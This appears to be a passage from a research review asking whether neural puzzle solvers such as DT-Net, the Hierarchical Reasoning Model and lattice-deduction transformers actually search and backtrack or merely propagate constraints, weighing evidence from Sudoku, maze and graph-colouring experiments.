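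They also compared DT-Net's answers with those of dead-end filling on about 143,000 mazes of various sizes, some with loops. The two gave the same output 98.8% of the time. On mazes without loops, this agreement is weak evidence about DT-Net's method, because there is only one route and every correct solver returns it. The mazes with loops are more informative, because dead-end filling leaves loops open and returns them along with the route. DT-Net made the same mistake, and running it for more than 30 rounds didn't help. A network that followed a wave or a depth-first search should have returned a single route.

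DT-Net stops behaving like dead-end filling when the start square has more than one neighbour. Dead-end filling would still solve such mazes if they have no loops, but DT-Net's accuracy on 9 × 9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, and it was lower the more neighbours the start had. Knutson and colleagues found no clear pattern in the errors and concluded that DT-Net has learned dead-end filling only approximately. Its training mazes never had a fork at the start, so it may have learned a rule that works only without one.

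The comparison also covers only final answers, so a different rule that leaves the same squares open would fit it equally well. Researchers can't infer the rule from when the network's activations stop changing either, because sometimes they never do. On some mazes that DT-Net solved correctly, its activations were still alternating between two states after 3,000 rounds. A network's activations can therefore change without changing its answer.

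If the open squares count as a plan, DT-Net probably revises it without guessing, which is evidence against the simple claim that any revision shows search. It doesn't refute the version with three conditions. While several corridors are open, the picture doesn't show which one to take, so the squares that disappear were not guiding a choice of route, and no other route replaces them. DT-Net also provides no evidence about whether search needs revision, because dead-end filling never requires a choice.

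### A network that rewrites its Sudoku grid

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a recurrent network, usually called HRM, for several kinds of puzzle. It has 27 million weights and keeps two internal states, a low-level one and a high-level one that it updates less often. It runs for up to 16 rounds, called segments, each with four low-level and two high-level updates. After every segment, an output layer can turn the high-level state into a complete answer, such as a digit for each square of a Sudoku, so researchers can watch the answer change.

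Wang and colleagues described the model's behavior on Sudoku as resembling a depth-first search, in which it "backtracks when it hits dead ends". On mazes, the model seemed to explore several paths at once, eliminate blocked or inefficient ones, and then outline a solution and refine it. The researchers based these cautiously worded descriptions on pictures of the model's intermediate answers.

The pictures of HRM's intermediate answers don't establish backtracking. HRM fills in the whole grid after every segment, so its answer never grows and shrinks like the path of a depth-first search. Changing parts of a full grid that breaks some rules looks more like local search. To show backtracking, a researcher would have to find a guess that the network reversed and some trace inside the network that the guess had failed.

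Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, tracked HRM's error on individual puzzles. Averaged over many puzzles, the error falls smoothly across segments, but on a single puzzle it usually drops quickly to a moderate level and stays there for many segments. Then it either suddenly falls to zero or never reaches it.

Averaging hides these jumps. If four puzzles each have 20 wrong squares until the model solves them in a single step, at segments 2, 5, 9 and 14, the average number of wrong squares goes from 20 to 15, 10, 5 and 0. That looks like steady improvement, although no single puzzle improved steadily. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, describe HRM as gradually refining its Sudoku solution. Their evidence is mostly averages, so it doesn't contradict the jumps that Ren and Liu found.

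Ren and Liu also plotted the path of HRM's state along the two directions in which it varied most, and sorted the runs into four kinds:

- The model finds the solution within the first few segments.
- It lingers around one point for many segments, then leaps away and finds the solution almost immediately.
- It wanders or oscillates, and the error stays high.
- It settles on a wrong answer and stays there.

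### Wrong answers that hold the network

In one puzzle that HRM solved after a long delay, Ren and Liu found two points that attracted the model's state, one with the right answer and one with a wrong answer. When they started the model near the right one, it reached the solution in one or two segments, but when they started it near the wrong one, it stayed there for many segments or permanently.

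To see what might hold it there, they scored grids by their repeated digits. Each extra copy of a digit in a row, column or box adds 1, so a correct grid scores 0. Changing one digit in a correct grid gives a score of 3, because the new digit already appears once each in its row, column and box. In their plot, the wrong answer sat in a shallow dip, and the score rose a little on the way to the solution before falling to 0.

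Hopfield and Tank's travelling salesman network gets stuck in a similar way. If HRM lowered a conflict score from one segment to the next, it would be doing local search, and its changes of answer would be steps in that search. Ren and Liu think it is too early to conclude that it does. A wrong answer at a local minimum of the score is consistent with local search, but they chose the score themselves and didn't show that the model computes it.

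HRM also changes answers that are already correct. Ren and Liu took completed grids and blanked out a single row or a single square. On these puzzles the model kept the right answer only about 75% of the time. In some runs it found the solution early and then replaced it with a wrong one, and in a few it never filled in the single missing digit correctly. They attribute this to the training, which used only very hard puzzles and so gave the model little practice with nearly finished ones. When they added partly solved copies of the training puzzles, these failures disappeared, and accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme, a benchmark of very hard puzzles, rose from 55.0% to 59.9%.

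The model dropped a correct answer even though the puzzle had not changed, which is the clearest evidence here against treating any revision as a sign of search. A count of changed digits would have included many revisions, none caused by a failed guess. The stricter criterion excludes these cases because it requires the network to drop a step after detecting that the step fails.

It is unclear whether HRM detects failures at all. Rodrigues and Kang trained probes on its state to tell whether a square's digit also appears elsewhere in its row, column or box, and the probes were about 88% accurate. But removing the probes' directions from the state changed the model's answers no more than removing random directions did. So the state contains information about conflicts, but there is no evidence that the model uses it in the form that the probes read.

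Replacing HRM's whole high-level state at the last step with the state from a different Sudoku lowered the share of correct squares by 66.7 percentage points and moved the answer towards the other puzzle. HRM therefore gets its answer from this state. This finding is comparable to the guidance condition, but the failure condition remains unsupported.

The state also changes more in the runs that fail. Rodrigues and Kang compared 93 solved and 107 failed puzzles. On solved puzzles, the size of the change from one segment to the next shrank from about 3.0 to 0.09. On failed puzzles, the state kept oscillating until the end. The oscillation could be a search that ran out of time or movement that isn't part of any search, and the size of the changes doesn't distinguish the two.

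### Maze paths that appear in one update

HRM finds most of its valid maze paths early. Rodrigues and Kang tested it on 30 × 30 mazes, counting a path as valid if it connected the start to the goal without crossing a wall or branching. At the first recorded step, 24.7% of its paths were valid. After one more update 88.7% were, and the share then levelled off near 93%.

This jump doesn't show whether the model revised anything. The share of valid paths rises when an update closes a gap, which extends the plan, and also when it removes an extra branch, which prunes the plan. Counting the squares that the update added to and removed from each maze's path could separate the two. Each segment also contains six smaller updates, so the model might eliminate routes, as Wang and colleagues described, before anyone reads out an answer.

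Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, saw the same difference between the two puzzles. HRM's state changed sharply after the first step on mazes and over several steps on Sudoku. They warn that observing the intermediate answers doesn't establish what causes the later updates.

They therefore added noise to the state at one square and measured where the change spread. In the high-level state on mazes, 37.3% of the change landed on squares at most one step away along the path, compared with 2.6% if it had spread evenly. Each update thus seems to pass information mainly between neighbouring squares, and repeated updates carry it further. This is how a wave spreads through a maze, but it doesn't rule out search, because the Sokoban network also updates locally and makes guesses.

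### Whether repeated guessing is search

Ren and Liu conclude that HRM guesses more than it reasons. To test this, they gave it more guesses in two ways. They relabelled the digits of each puzzle, for example by swapping every 3 with every 8, which produces an equivalent puzzle that looks new to the model. They also ran ten versions of the model saved at different points late in training. They counted only the runs in which the model stopped on its own within the allowed number of segments, and took the most common answer among them.

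Nine relabelled copies of each puzzle raised accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%. The ten saved versions alone raised it to 64.2%, and the two methods together raised it to 85.4%. When the researchers also trained the model on partly solved puzzles, accuracy reached 96.9%.

The attempts are far from independent. If each had an independent 55% chance of success, at least one of nine would succeed on more than 99.9% of puzzles. Voting is a harder test, since several matching wrong answers can outvote one right answer, but the 73.2% result still suggests that the attempts often fail on the same puzzles. The saved versions improved the result because they failed on partly different puzzles.

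Trying many answers and picking one is search under the loose definition and selection in Abram Demski's sense. But ordinary code relabels the digits and counts the votes, so this search happens outside the network, as it did when language models wrote many short CountDown answers for an external check to sort through. The improvement from extra guesses shows that single runs are unreliable, but it doesn't show that the network searches within a run.

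Within a run, HRM has one ingredient of search besides guessing, a separate output that estimates how good the current answer is and determines whether to stop. Producing an answer, rating it poorly and going on to another is a way of generating and testing candidates. But this output can only end the run, and no one has shown that it influences which answer comes next. HRM still changed its answers when Rodrigues and Kang switched the output off and ran all 16 segments, so the changes don't depend on it. HRM is therefore best described as a network that guesses and sometimes replaces its guess, and there is only weak evidence that it does so because the guess failed.

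Ren and Liu's distinction between guessing and reasoning also differs from the one between search and propagation. By reasoning they mean approaching the solution gradually, which propagation does and depth-first search often doesn't. A depth-first solver can also appear stuck until it abandons the wrong guess that was blocking it and propagation fills in the rest of the grid, so sudden success is not evidence against search.

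### A solver that only removes digits

It is hard to tell what HRM is doing because its guesses and its deductions share the same state. Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026), in *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, built a solver that keeps them in view. It stores a list of the digits that are still possible in each square, 729 entries for an empty Sudoku. A small transformer with 800,000 weights reads the list, and ordinary code repeats these steps:

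1. The network gives each remaining digit a confidence between 0 and 1, and the program deletes digits that score below about 0.1.
2. A separate output of the network estimates whether the list still allows a solution. If it doesn't, or if a square has no digits left, the program abandons the attempt and starts again from the original puzzle.
3. If the puzzle is neither solved nor contradictory, the program picks a random undecided square and keeps only the digit that the network favours there.

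Many attempts run side by side until one finds a solution. Within an attempt, the list of candidate digits only shrinks. A guess keeps one digit in a square and deletes the others, so it shortens the list just as a deduction does. Someone who saw only the list might mistake the process for pure propagation. A state that changes in only one direction is therefore not enough to rule out search.

The network learns to approximate a perfect deduction, which keeps a digit only if at least one solution that fits the current list uses it. Davis and colleagues write it as

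ded(a) = α(γ(a) ∩ P),

where a is the list, γ(a) is the set of all grids that the list allows, P is the set of the puzzle's solutions, and α turns a set of grids back into a list. If two solutions remain and a square holds 4 in one and 7 in the other, the new list keeps both digits there. If the puzzle has only one solution, the perfect deduction leaves one digit in every square. A network that learned it exactly would solve every ordinary Sudoku in one step and never guess.

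The trained network falls short of this, so the solver still has to search. On Sudoku-Extreme, the first deduction solved only 10.9% of the puzzles. With at most one round of search, 75% of the 422,786 test puzzles remained unsolved, and with at most 10,000 rounds, 0.0025% remained unsolved. Across three separately trained networks, the solver gave 4 wrong answers in about 1.27 million attempts. When it fails, it almost always runs out of time without giving an answer.

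More training reduced the need for search. When Davis and colleagues trained the network four times as long, the median number of passes per solved puzzle fell from 1,142 to 162. Search mattered more on unfamiliar puzzles. On a Sudoku variant made of joined hexagons, networks trained on puzzles with six to eight hexagons solved 78.9% of nine- and ten-hexagon puzzles in a single pass and 99.4% with search.

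This solver counts against the claim that a searcher must backtrack. Many of its guesses fail, and when one does, it discards the whole attempt instead of going back to an earlier choice. Abandoning a failed attempt still seems to be a revision, though a very large one, because the program does it in response to the failure. But ordinary code again makes that revision, while the network only deletes digits, recognises contradictions and suggests which digit to guess.

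### Adding backtracking to the solver

Starting over wastes work if every attempt runs into the same dead end. In the preprint *Anatomy of a Sound Neural Reasoner*, Komissarov (2026) tried to fix this by rebuilding the solver and adding a depth-first search that stores the list before each guess. When a guess fails, the program restores the stored list, excludes the failed digit and tries another. It also keeps a shared record of complete grids that broke the rules, so later attempts don't check them again. An exact checker tests every complete grid, so the solver never gives a wrong answer, though it may give none.

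Komissarov trained a network on 6 × 6 Sudokus with 20 given digits and tested two versions of it on 180 harder ones with 14. The version that starts over solved 76.1% of them, and its checker rejected 74,864 wrong grids, many of them repeats. The version that backtracks did so 5,120 times and had only 50 grids rejected, but it solved exactly the same puzzles. Giving both versions less search time made no difference either.

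The record of rejected grids may explain much of the reduction, because the program treats a recorded grid as a dead end and doesn't send it to the checker again. The network failed on 43 puzzles, so 50 rejections average just over one per failed puzzle. Backtracking may also have saved work, but the figure doesn't separate its effect from the record's.

Backtracking didn't solve more puzzles, because the errors came before the first guess. On this harder set, a single pass of the network reduced 99.8% of the blank squares to one digit, so almost nothing was left to guess. The first pass had deleted a digit that the solution needed in all 43 failed puzzles and in none of the 137 solved ones. Two more networks, trained from different random starting points, showed the same pattern.

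If a square needs a 5 but the first pass leaves only a 2, every list the program stores afterwards lacks the 5, so backtracking can't restore it. A classical solver doesn't have this problem, because its deductions before the first guess are always correct. Making the program more cautious didn't help, because the network gave the needed digits a confidence below 0.02.

The errors depended on which digits appeared in the puzzle. Komissarov ran the first pass eight times with the digits relabelled and kept every digit that at least one pass kept. The same network then solved all 180 puzzles without further training. On 9 × 9 puzzles with 25 given digits, training on relabelled puzzles raised accuracy from at most 0.6% to an average of 96.5%. Relabelling also helped HRM, which suggests that both networks learned patterns tied to particular digits that the rules of Sudoku don't justify.

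Starting over can therefore recover from an error that backtracking can't, provided the attempts differ. The original solver randomly relabels or rearranges the puzzle at every step, so a new attempt may keep the digit that the last one deleted. Komissarov's solver made the same first pass each time, so each attempt repeated the same mistake.

Komissarov's solver does backtrack, but the backtracking contributed no solved puzzles because the answers came from the first pass. Finding such a mechanism inside a trained network would therefore show that the network searches, but not that it solves its puzzles by searching. To test whether it does, researchers would also have to disable the mechanism and see which puzzles the network could no longer solve.

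Komissarov concludes that, on puzzles with many clues, solvers of this kind predict the answer in one shot and use search mainly to save computation. The test puzzles limit how widely this conclusion applies. They left little for search to do, since an ordinary backtracking program typically needs no guesses on the 6 × 6 sets and three on the 9 × 9 set. There are also only about fifty essentially different 6 × 6 grids, and 179 of the 180 solutions in the harder test set were rearranged or relabelled versions of training solutions. On Sudoku-Extreme, where Davis and colleagues tested the original solver, one deduction is rarely enough and most of the improvement comes from search.

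The study has other limits. Komissarov compared the new solver with a rebuilt version of the original that had been trained without relabelled digits, although relabelling is part of the original method. AI agents wrote the code, ran the experiments and drafted the paper. Komissarov checked the main numbers against the raw results but did not review all the code line by line. The finding that failures begin in the first pass is better supported than most, because it held in several networks and led to the correct prediction that relabelling would help.

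### Graph colouring, where the network has to guess

Komissarov also tested a problem that deduction can't start. The task was to give each of 40 points in a random graph one of three colours so that joined points always differ, with no colours filled in at the beginning. Swapping any two colours throughout a valid colouring gives another valid colouring, so every point can have every colour in some solution. Perfect deduction therefore has no candidate colours to delete, and the solver has to guess first. In a Sudoku with one solution, by contrast, perfect deduction would finish the puzzle.

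The network's first pass settled only 1.4% of the points, and backtracking began to help. On graphs where each point had three neighbours on average, backtracking was 2.9 percentage points more accurate than starting over, averaged over three trained networks. The individual gains were 0.3, 4.5 and 3.8 percentage points. Accuracy varied from about 5% to 32% between training runs, so the size of the gain is very uncertain, though backtracking did better in all three networks.

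Backtracking didn't help on every set of graphs. On graphs whose nodes had four neighbours on average, the solver failed every time after its standard training. After Komissarov trained it with 48 example solutions per graph instead of 12, it solved 15.2% by starting over and 14.3% by backtracking, a difference of about one graph. The network with standard training had solved only 1.9% even with twelve times as much search time. An ordinary backtracking program solved all these graphs, usually in about a millisecond.

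Colouring is the best test here of the restricted claim that a network must revise when its choices are unforced and it can't hold all the options, but it supports the claim only weakly. Nothing forces the first choices, the hints are poor, and backtracking after a failure helped a little where the solver worked at all. But starting over, which also abandons failed guesses, gave most of the same improvement, and better training helped far more than either. Both solvers also used ordinary code to undo their guesses, so the experiment measures what backtracking adds to a trained network, not whether a network would learn to backtrack by itself on such graphs.
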